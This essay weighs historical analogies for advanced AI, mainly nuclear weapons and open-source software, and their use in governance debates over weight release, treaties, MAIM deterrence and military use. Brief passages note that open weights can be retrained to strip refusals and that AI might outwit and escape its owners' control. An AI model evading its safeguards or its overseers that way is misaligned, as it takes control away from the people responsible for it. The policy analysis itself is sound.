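# Which Historical Comparison Fits Advanced AI: Nuclear Weapons, Open-Source Software or Something Else

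## What it means to place AI in a reference class

People who argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often begin by comparing it with something older, such as nuclear weapons or open-source software (programs whose human-readable code anyone may read, change and share). Others compare it with electricity, a virus or a new species. Each comparison implies a forecast of how AI will turn out and a policy to match. The nuclear comparison suggests treaties and inspectors, while the software comparison suggests letting AI circulate freely.

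The choice of comparison matters most clearly when a company decides whether to publish the weights of a very capable AI model. An AI model is a trained AI system, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Training sets those numbers. A program starts with random values, has the model predict the next word of a text, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Training requires compute, meaning computing power and the chips that supply it. The largest models take many thousands of specialized chips weeks or months to train. Running a trained model requires far less compute.

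Training produces a file of weights. The company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, or it can post the file for download. A system released the second way is called an open-weight model, and anyone can download, run and alter its weights. They can also train it further, which can remove the refusals the company put in. The company cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

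Suppose a company asks two advisers whether to publish its AI model's weights. One says that the weights are like a bomb design, which no sane person would publish, so they must stay locked up. The other says that the weights are like Linux, the freely shared operating system on which much of the internet runs. Linux became useful and secure because everybody could have it, this adviser argues, so the company should publish the weights. Neither adviser has said what the model can do, who lacks that ability today, or what a malicious person would need besides the weights.

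### Four ways of reasoning from the known to the new

A reference class is a set of past cases used to predict how a new case will turn out. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among those cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to explain both with a story, retold in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023). About fifty years before the interview, he and a group at the Hebrew University were writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision-making. He asked everyone to write down privately when they would hand in the finished book, and all the answers fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and could recall none that had finished in less than seven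 or eight years.

The reference class here is teams writing a new curriculum, and the base rate of failure is 40%. The expert had known these figures and still wrote down an optimistic date. Forecasters call the statistics of the class the outside view and the particulars of the case the inside view, and they usually advise starting with the outside view. Econlib's *Outside first* (2015) quotes an example in which someone who wants to know whether a certain family has a pet starts with the share of American households that own one, about 62%, and then adjusts that number based on what is known about the family.

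An analogy is an inference that two things alike in some known respects are alike in another. It needs only one earlier case and yields no base rate. Much of what people call reference-class reasoning about AI is analogy in this sense. Humanity has invented nuclear weapons only once, for example, and one case is not enough to calculate how often an outcome occurs.

An explanatory model describes the parts and causes that make a technology work, and it yields predictions that can fail. A crude model for the release decision might be that a would-be poisoner needs a recipe, ingredients and laboratory skill, and the AI model supplies only the recipe, so publishing the AI model should increase attempts much more than successes. One can say in advance what evidence would show this prediction to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* reports a similar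 distinction by the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones. People judge an analogy by how similar the two things are, and an explanatory model by how well it accounts for the evidence.

### When an argument by analogy holds

Written out, the argument has three lines. B has features P and Q. A has P. So A has Q.

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy for life on other planets. The Earth orbits the sun, turns on its axis, has a moon, obeys gravity and supports life. Mars shares the other features but, as far as anyone knew, had no life. Reid concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose life there. His caution was justified, because none of the shared features has been shown to produce living things.

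Adding similarities does not necessarily make an analogy stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately silly example from Peter Achinstein. Among swans, the relation "has the same color as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments: everything matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if B also matches C then A matches C. Swans of the same color tend to gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do too. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the ancient planet is the better candidate for life because cold hinders life.

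The three lines leave out a connection between P and Q. Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book shaped the modern discussion, required this connection to be causal, meaning that P must help bring about Q in the case already understood. As a universal rule, this is slightly too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and in 1749 he predicted a thirteenth, that metal points would attract lightning too. His prediction was correct, although he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth. Paul Bartha's later version therefore requires only some clear connection between P and Q in the understood case, and no critical difference in the new case that would break it.

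Still, Franklin's next sentence was "Let the experiment be made." A company cannot publish its model's weights as an experiment and then take them back, and nobody has a long list of properties that reliably occur together across technologies. For AI, then, the closest to a usable version is Hesse's strict one, in which the argument holds if P causes Q.

The same reasoning applies to the two advisers. Linux is a file that anyone may copy and change (P), and publication made it safer (Q), but copying alone did not. Its defenders say outsiders made it safer by reading the code, finding faults and sending in repairs. The adviser who compares AI to Linux therefore needs to show that outsiders can also find and repair faults in weights, which are numbers and not readable instructions. Publishing a bomb design is reckless to the extent that the design is what a murderous reader was missing and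 that the victims have no defense. The adviser who compares AI to the bomb must show that both conditions hold for this AI model.

LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes a dispute over some researchers' proposal to withhold AI systems that people might misuse. Opponents compared AI research with cybersecurity, where announcing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers because defenders can patch the software. Maas points out that AI may exploit social weaknesses, which can be much harder to fix than software, or impossible. AI may therefore lack the ready fix that made disclosure safe in cybersecurity.

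### One case, many classes

Even a large stock of past cases would not settle these disputes, as philosophers of probability have known since the nineteenth century. Every person and event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the reference class problem. In *The Logic of Chance*, John Venn imagined that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. If John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, the first figure is a reason to stay away and the second a reason to go. Both figures are correct, and neither shows which one applies to him.

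In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach's answer to the reference class problem was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible for insurance companies, but it fails when the narrow class contains only three people, or when two narrow classes overlap and neither contains the other. Some philosophers tried to avoid the problem by defining probability as something other than a frequency, but Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the other main interpretations face versions of the same problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, are more optimistic about predictions for many individuals at once, where statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem. Those tools cannot solve it for a single case, such as the arrival of advanced AI.

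Kahneman's advice was to pick several reference classes and compare them. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right; if they disagree, "you need to do some more thinking." With AI they disagree widely, so the forecaster has to return to the details of the case. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay on forecasting, points out that choosing a base rate requires first deciding which events are similar, and that if this choice is subjective, the apparent outside view begins to look like "inside-views all the way down".

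### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called it "reference class tennis" when two people each insist on their own reference class. His example was a three-way dispute about AI that improves its own design. A blogger who signed as "taw" put belief in such AI among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by taw's count had come true 0% of the time. The economist Robin Hanson put such AI among the rare moments when growth sped up. By Hanson's figures, the human population doubled every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen years. Extrapolating from these, Hanson expected the economy to double every week or two in the next phase. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to join in, he would choose the origin of life and the switch from evolution to human design,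 and would infer that anyone who expects business as usual will look absurdly cautious.

The same question therefore drew three reference classes and three different forecasts, which were little change, a worldwide boom, and a break with all earlier history. Yudkowsky observes that whichever outcome occurs, people will say AI turned out to be similar to the class behind the correct forecast, but by then it will be too late for the similarity to help anyone predict the outcome.

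Yudkowsky accepted predictions from past cases when those cases are numerous and resemble the next case as closely as they resemble one another. Christmas shopping meets this condition. In one experiment, people who planned their shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before the holiday, people who were simply asked for a date said four days, and both groups finished about three days before. That figure is a better prediction for next year's shoppers than their own plans. Agriculture, the origin of life and a self-improving computer program do not resemble one another that closely, so Yudkowsky preferred causal reasoning for such questions, even if it gave only weak and vague predictions.

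Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the argument with one extrapolation, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He said the important question was how well grounded the abstractions were, and that "intelligence" and "self-improving" needed a track record as much as "growth mode" did. This is a fair reply, because an explanation built on untested concepts can mislead as badly as an ill-chosen reference class. But Hanson also concedes the main point, which is that neither man could win by naming a class. LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* describes how arguments end when people try to win that way, with each side insisting on its own reference class and refusing to continue.

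### Fifty-five analogies and six features

Maas's review for LawAI gives a non-exhaustive list of 55 analogies for AI, sorted by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. It also notes the policies each analogy brings to mind. "Field of science" suggests openness and freedom of research. "Nuclear weapons" suggests arms races between states and the spread of dangerous capabilities, and "the new electricity" suggests effects across every industry and the question of who gains. The analogies also differ on whether humanity has a parent's duties toward AI, as "mind children" implies, or none, as "slave" implies. Members of the general public make other comparisons. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of their metaphors for AI, 5% of the answers likened it to a library and 3% to a teacher.

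Maas holds that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for a figure of speech, which may sway an audience (as experiments with metaphors for crime suggest) without predicting anything. But an analogy used to predict what will happen after a file is published can be wrong. Critics such as Matthew Barnett and Boaz Barak would avoid most AI analogies for their own reasons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends them after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that many of those works do not depend on close similarity, and that discovering a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is true, but discovering that the policy would fail requires knowing which differences matter.

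Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, goes some way toward saying which, by using three comparisons at once: nuclear technology for the risks, the Industrial Revolution for the economic upheaval, and earlier waves of computing for the way the technology spreads. Taking the comparisons apart like this leaves six features on which they differ:

- Scale of harm: the worst that one use, or one accident, could do. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, and most software faults cost time and money.
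- Scarcity of ingredients. Building a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which few can make. Writing a program takes a computer.
- Ease of copying, once a first example exists. The second bomb needs as much uranium as the first, whereas the second copy of a program costs almost nothing.
- Possibility of recall, meaning whether anyone can withdraw the thing after it has spread. A government can dismantle a warhead; nobody has a practical way to gather in every copy of a popular file, or every member of an invasive species.
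- Breadth of use. Hatz reports this as a standard objection to the nuclear comparison: a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, and AI, like electricity, has uses throughout the economy.
- Whether the thing acts by itself. Bombs, programs such as Linux and power stations do what their operators set them to do, with accidents. Animals pursue ends of their own, and people who compare AI with a new species think that it will too.

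The familiar comparisons combine ease of making and ease of copying in ways that AI may not. A nuclear bomb is hard to make and hard to copy, while Linux is easy to copy and anyone with a computer and enough skill can write more of it. A leading AI model needs scarce chips and a great deal of money to train, but as Makrehchi notes, it spreads easily once someone releases the weights. It is closer to the bomb in how hard it is to make and closer to Linux in how easy it is to copy, so an adviser who uses only one of these comparisons leaves out something relevant to a company deciding whether to release the weights.

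## The view that advanced AI is like nuclear weapons

Most people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are thinking of superintelligence, a future AI that would far surpass humans at nearly every mental task. They expect its arrival to resemble 1945. One country would hold a power that no other country could counter, its rivals would rush to match it, and the world would have at most a few years to agree on rules.

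### The case for the comparison

The comparison rests first on how bad the worst outcome could be. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* recounts that in May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement ranking the danger of human extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". One signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. He worries about control because, he says, there is no "good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*).

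Hinton's reason is that AI could outwit its owners, which bombs cannot do. The statement compares the size of the two dangers but does not specify how AI would cause harm. The size of the danger is also harder to establish for AI than for nuclear weapons, whose effects anyone could see in photographs after Hiroshima. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb program founded in 1945, gathered more than 60 specialists to discuss the comparison. According to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they judged the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons to be certain and fairly well understood, and those of AI to be uncertain and still changing.

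The case for a race between rival powers is stronger because its advocates can name a cause. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call superintelligence "the most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb". They argue that a country that had it alone could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond. It might find every hidden submarine, or build missile defenses good enough to stop a counterattack. States raced for the bomb because they feared what would happen if an enemy got it first, and a government that believed AI could give a rival this kind of advantage would have the same motive. But a government that expects AI to be more like a better engine has much less reason to race.

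Supporters also point out that scientists are warning the public in advance, as a few physicists warned governments in the 1930s. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, treats the bomb's development as a case study for this reason. Zaidi and Dafoe do the same in a 2021 history, which Hatz summarizes. They describe the years just after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential Americans considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. Between 1944 and 1951, governments listened to proposals that would normally have sounded naive. If AI produces a similar shock, people who have already written a plan may have a short time to get it adopted.

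### Secrecy, spies and the failure of international control

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Hendrycks and colleagues recount how the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a chain reaction, in which an atom struck by one neutron releases two or more, which strike further atoms. Szilárd patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. When German chemists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, he asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing on the subject, but a French group published anyway.

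Katja Grace, who examined the episode in 2015, concluded that Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best. His efforts probably helped bring about later censorship, and they made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. The modest lesson for AI is that a scientist who sees the danger early can make colleagues more careful, but a single laboratory that disagrees can still publish the result.

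Szilárd also drafted the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. He feared that Hitler would get one first, and the American program began as a race against Germany. People who cite that race to justify hurrying with AI seldom mention that Germany turned out to be nowhere near building a bomb.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and several others passed designs from the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the bomb, to Moscow. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb. Ord argues that even if a leading AI company had security as tight as Los Alamos did, its key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. The company would then have very little time to do what some people suggest, which is to race ahead and use its lead to work on safety just before building something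 dangerous. If anything, leaks are a bigger problem for AI than they were for the bomb. Fuchs's information saved the Soviets time, but they still had to mine uranium and build reactors, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

Zaidi and Dafoe object to secrecy for different reasons, arguing that it damages deliberation inside an organization and destroys the trust that cooperation requires. This mattered after World War II, when the United States tried to put the bomb under international control.

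The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written for the State Department by a group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear activities itself. The group did not believe inspectors could catch every violation if nations kept running their own nuclear plants. Under its proposal, a country's operation of its own mine or enrichment plant would be evidence of a violation, whatever the country claimed to be doing. Three months later, Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. His plan added penalties that no country could veto and had the United States give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

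The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 paper for the research organization RAND, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that a proposal which locks in one country's lead will never look fair to its rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe give a longer list of causes, including Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. The difference matters to anyone drafting an AI treaty. Better terms might have saved the plan if its terms were the problem, but no draft would have helped if the two governments already distrusted each other too much.

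The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, did much better than the 1946 plans. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work toward disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the treaty's success to changes since 1946. Each superpower could now destroy the other, and neither gained from more countries having nuclear weapons. They doubt that a comparable agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. On this account, the treaty came after the arms race that the 1946 plans had tried to prevent, so an agreement on AI may also come only after an arms race.

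### An atomic energy agency for AI

The most popular proposal drawn from this history is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium into weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed an equivalent for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Sam Altman of OpenAI has also called for one. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he recommended a similar international institution.

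Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed who discuss this idea also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Its inspectors weigh and count a physical material, while AI is software that changes quickly and leaves much less to count. Some proposals would therefore have inspectors track chips instead. Private companies do most of the work in AI, and no AI event has yet united governments as Hiroshima did. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable shared these doubts, and the resulting policy options favor gradual steps, such as norms and confidence-building measures, over copying the nuclear system. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

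Altman has also suggested a domestic agency like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects power plants. This comparison with reactors assumes less than the one with weapons, because people can think AI developers should show that their systems are reasonably safe without believing that AI could end the world. Operators of modern reactors must demonstrate that certain risks stay below a set threshold, and several writers want AI developers to meet the same standard. Hatz finds this part of the literature fairly optimistic. However, engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail because they know how its pumps and valves work, and AI developers have no comparable understanding of how their systems work internally.

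### A Manhattan Project for AI

Other people look at the same history and want a new Manhattan Project for AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the government to race for advanced AI with a program modeled on the original project. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes a role for the Army, which built and guarded the secret cities where the scientists worked in the 1940s.

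It is unclear what a Manhattan Project for AI would add. The original put government money and direction behind research that no company would have paid for. The Federation of American Scientists puts its cost at under $50 billion, compared with more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centers, nearly all of it private. Several people at the roundtable objected to Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project, because the companies building the most advanced AI are largely outside government.

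A government could still offer secrecy and protection from spies. But the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, even with paper documents and a fenced town in the desert. A modern version would need enormous data centers that a rival could see from space. Hendrycks and colleagues think the rival would then act. They do not expect China or Russia to wait to be defeated after another government announces a drive for decisive superiority.

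### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues offer their own nuclear-inspired strategy instead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 extinction statement; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side dared to attack because the other would still be able to destroy it. With the additions that Hendrycks and Khoja made later, the reasoning goes like this:

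1. One state comes close to building superintelligence before anyone else has it.
2. If that state keeps control of the system, it could dominate its rivals or disarm them. No promise of peaceful use would reassure them.
3. If it loses control of the system, its rivals are in danger anyway.
4. The rivals therefore want to stop the project in either case.
5. They are able to. The data centers are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.
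6. Knowing all this, the first state decides not to try.

The first five steps give only a motive and a means for attack, and deterrence appears at the sixth. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the first five already describe the world, and their recommendations are meant to get states to the sixth without a war. They recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, from spying and covert cyberattacks up to physical strikes on data centers. They also recommend that states build data centers far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid panic.

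Despite the name, MAIM works quite differently from nuclear deterrence. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it needs weapons that can survive the attack and must know who launched it. Under MAIM, it strikes first, at a research project, and needs neither. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the difference, describing the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid and likening the policy to American action against Iran's nuclear program. A state practicing MAIM also has to judge what another country's researchers are about to achieve, whereas a state retaliating under MAD responds to an attack that has already happened.

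Preventive attack is the better nuclear precedent, and its record is mixed. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States had the motive and the means but did not do it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. This counts against the claim that states will routinely sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a few Chinese bombs did not threaten to give China control of the world, as superintelligence might. That is a fair reply, but it means the strategy works only if leaders believe in superintelligence before anyone has built it.

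Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a simpler objection. A state that stops loses its program, while one that carries on loses it only if a rival's sabotage succeeds, and wins otherwise. Carrying on therefore looks at least as good whether or not the sabotage succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project from sabotage is expensive and slows it down, and that a state which ignores every warning gives its rivals grounds to "consider sober next steps". This repairs the argument by adding a penalty for carrying on, but that penalty has to come from escalation beyond sabotage, which means war.

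Critics also ask what would set off an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's main answer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no humans involved. David Abecassis argues that this could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They add that deterrence can survive some vagueness, because American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying where the line is, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The hint may be the reason, but that is hard to know. It is also unusually hard to tell when AI research has crossed the line, because companies hand over their research to AI gradually, and a foreign intelligence service would have to work out from outside when that research no longer depended on people.

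### How close the comparison has to be

Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz found them by searching academic databases, preprints and the web, and excluded works that mentioned the analogy without discussing a nuclear case in detail or that made no recommendations. The works fall into four areas: how societies first handled the technology, strategy between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

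Nuclear history can be useful to scholars even if AI does not closely resemble a bomb. Some borrow concepts from it. Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined ideas about nuclear rivalry with ideas about patent races and found, surprisingly, that spending on safety can raise the total risk, because a developer who feels safer may release an immature system sooner. Others treat episodes such as the Baruch Plan as warnings. Still others use the plans of 1946 to make radical ideas respectable again. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal for international control, and it helps their case that serious people once put that proposal to governments.

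These uses are real, but the 43 works were written by people who had already found a lesson in nuclear history, so they cannot show how often the comparison misleads. The result about safety spending follows from the incentives in the race that Stafford and colleagues analyzed and doesn't depend on the comparison with missiles. Whether a proposal to copy a nuclear institution, such as an IAEA for AI, would work still depends on how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

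Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz describe three of those differences in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). First, AI has far more uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear fission has been weapons, while most uses of AI will probably be commercial. Second, AI has no ingredient that a few countries can keep from everyone else, as they can with enriched uranium and plutonium. Kahn and Horowitz consider chips a poor substitute. Third, even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the advantage a country gets from AI, as from engines or aircraft carriers, depends on how good its technology is.

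Kahn and Horowitz allow an exception to the last point. Superintelligence, they concede, might give its creator a lasting advantage all at once, although they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Most of the disagreement arises because people who compare AI with the bomb are usually talking about superintelligence, while their critics are usually talking about the AI that banks and armies are buying. Kahn and Horowitz would govern that AI through bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which is sensible but would not reassure someone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

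### Whose finger is on the button

By September 2026 the comparison was so common that Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judged it the dominant one. Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of it: command and control, safety, and the talk of a new Manhattan Project. The critique aims to give the US government more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a crash program would leave it less. On safety, the two cases differ because the government itself oversaw the safeguards on American nuclear weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, whereas AI companies mostly design their own.

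Gibbons writes most about command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere, using equipment that an aide carries close by. The head of an AI company can also affect millions of people by deciding alone to release a system, but any harm comes later, if other people use the system to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear analogy, according to which nothing in the nuclear world is like the public release of "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

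Gibbons finds the comparison useful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it. In some other nuclear states, more than one person has to agree.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

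The question of command became a practical one in a dispute early in 2026. Anthropic was supplying its AI model, Claude, to the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic said that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The department insisted that it be allowed "any lawful use".

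In the last week of February, the department threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to serve national defense. Anthropic called the threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to national security, and still refused to comply. The government then stopped using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered military contractors not to do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day.

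In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson partly sided with the government, using an analogy from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In January Amodei had said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson took the comparison as true and argued that nuclear weapons change what the United States can do, since it can bomb Iran but dares not bomb North Korea. If a private company had invented them and tried to dictate terms to the military, he wrote, the government would "absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". So if AI is becoming that powerful, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military. Thompson concluded that the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will either destroy it or remove Amodei.

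Amodei used the comparison to argue that a dangerous technology should stay out of the wrong hands. But saying that AI is as powerful as a nuclear weapon does not settle who should control it, and governments have always controlled nuclear weapons. Anyone who uses the comparison to urge caution therefore gives the state an argument for taking control of AI.

Thompson's conclusion is weaker than it looks. Thompson accepts that current AI does not rival the US military and is arguing about where AI is heading. In February 2026 Anthropic had no monopoly, as the OpenAI deal showed within hours. The customer could buy from another supplier, so Anthropic was not dictating to anyone by declining to sell for two purposes.

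Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, makes an argument that does not depend on the nuclear comparison. Luckey asks who should decide what "autonomous" or "defensive" means in the middle of a war, and says it should be people whom voters can remove. This argument is better than Thompson's. It applies to surveillance software as much as to superintelligence, and Anthropic's best answer to it is limited. The company says the law has not caught up with AI, because the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant and AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Thompson shares some of that worry and thinks Congress should address it with new laws.

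In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress prohibited private ownership of the material for bombs, which supports Thompson's view that states do not leave such things to companies. The act also transferred the nuclear program from the Army to a civilian commission. Hegseth, by contrast, acted by decree on behalf of the military, and even Thompson thought the order went beyond what the law allowed. Gibbons's point about command also applies here, because moving the decision from a company's chief executive to a president makes it more accountable to voters but can still leave one person in charge.

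Thompson does not fully apply the nuclear comparison either. In the same essay he defends open release, arguing that the best defense against AI will be more AI, so spreading it widely makes everyone safer. Few people would say this about warheads, though Thompson can fairly answer that the nuclear premise was Amodei's and that he was only drawing out its consequences. But when he gives his own view of who should have AI, he reasons about it the way people reason about software.

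## The view that AI is like open-source software

Thompson's preference for open release is common in the technology industry. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies published an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Krikorian (2026), whose employer, Mozilla, was one of the original signatories, puts their number at 35 in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by August 2, including Amazon, the Linux Foundation and OpenAI, which mostly sells access to closed models. Anthropic did not sign.

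Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) bases its case on the history of open-source software. Its signatories recall that in the 1980s most people expected software to advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Programmers who shared their code challenged that belief, and their software now supports most of the internet and parts of the US military. The signatories think the United States "faces a similar choice" with AI.

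### Why open-source software succeeded

Linus Torvalds started Linux in 1991 and let anyone change it. It now runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used this history to defend releasing the weights of the company's Llama models. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, summarize his argument that open AI will overtake closed AI just as Linux overtook the closed versions of Unix, an older operating system. Zuckerberg also claimed that open models could be safer than closed ones, which is a much bolder claim than that their benefits outweigh their risks.

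Dean Ball's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* sets out several sound economic reasons for companies to give software away. Few firms can write every component of a modern website, and fewer still can keep all of it secure for years, so they share the work. Many programmers already know the popular open tools when they start a new job. A business that builds on open software can also switch tools, or modify the one it has, if it dislikes a supplier's plans. Ball expects these reasons to apply to AI too. The supplier of a closed model can change it without asking customers, while a downloaded model stays as it was.

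The security argument comes from Eric Raymond, a programmer who studied how Linux grew. Raymond had believed that a small group of experts should build an operating system in isolation, like a cathedral. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sometimes published more than one new version a day and let thousands of strangers look for faults, an approach Raymond compared to a bazaar. Raymond concluded in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Many people can look for faults at the same time because they need to coordinate only with whoever runs the project, and each of them uses the program a little differently and knows different tools. Torvalds added that the person who finds a fault is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

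### "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?"

In March 2024 the venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued on X about whether AI was more like software or nuclear weapons (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI, defended the company against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla asked whether Andreessen would open source the Manhattan Project, and said that AI mattered more for national security.

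Andreessen first accepted the comparison with nuclear weapons for the sake of argument. He said the Manhattan Project had security vetting, internal surveillance and armed guards, whereas OpenAI had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He said a spy could bribe the cleaners, and he assumed that China was already downloading the American labs' work every night. He then called the comparison absurd, saying "AI isn't nukes, it's math."

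The point about spies is stronger. If China can steal the weights, keeping them from the public does little for Khosla's main purpose of beating China, though it still keeps them from people without a spy agency's resources. Khosla also saw this weakness, but concluded that the government should help the labs with security.

Andreessen's remark about math is a weak argument, since the physics of a chain reaction is math too. Khosla's question understates his case, because someone with a published bomb design would still need to find uranium, while someone with published weights has no such material to find. But neither man said what an AI model could do that would justify guarding it like a bomb.

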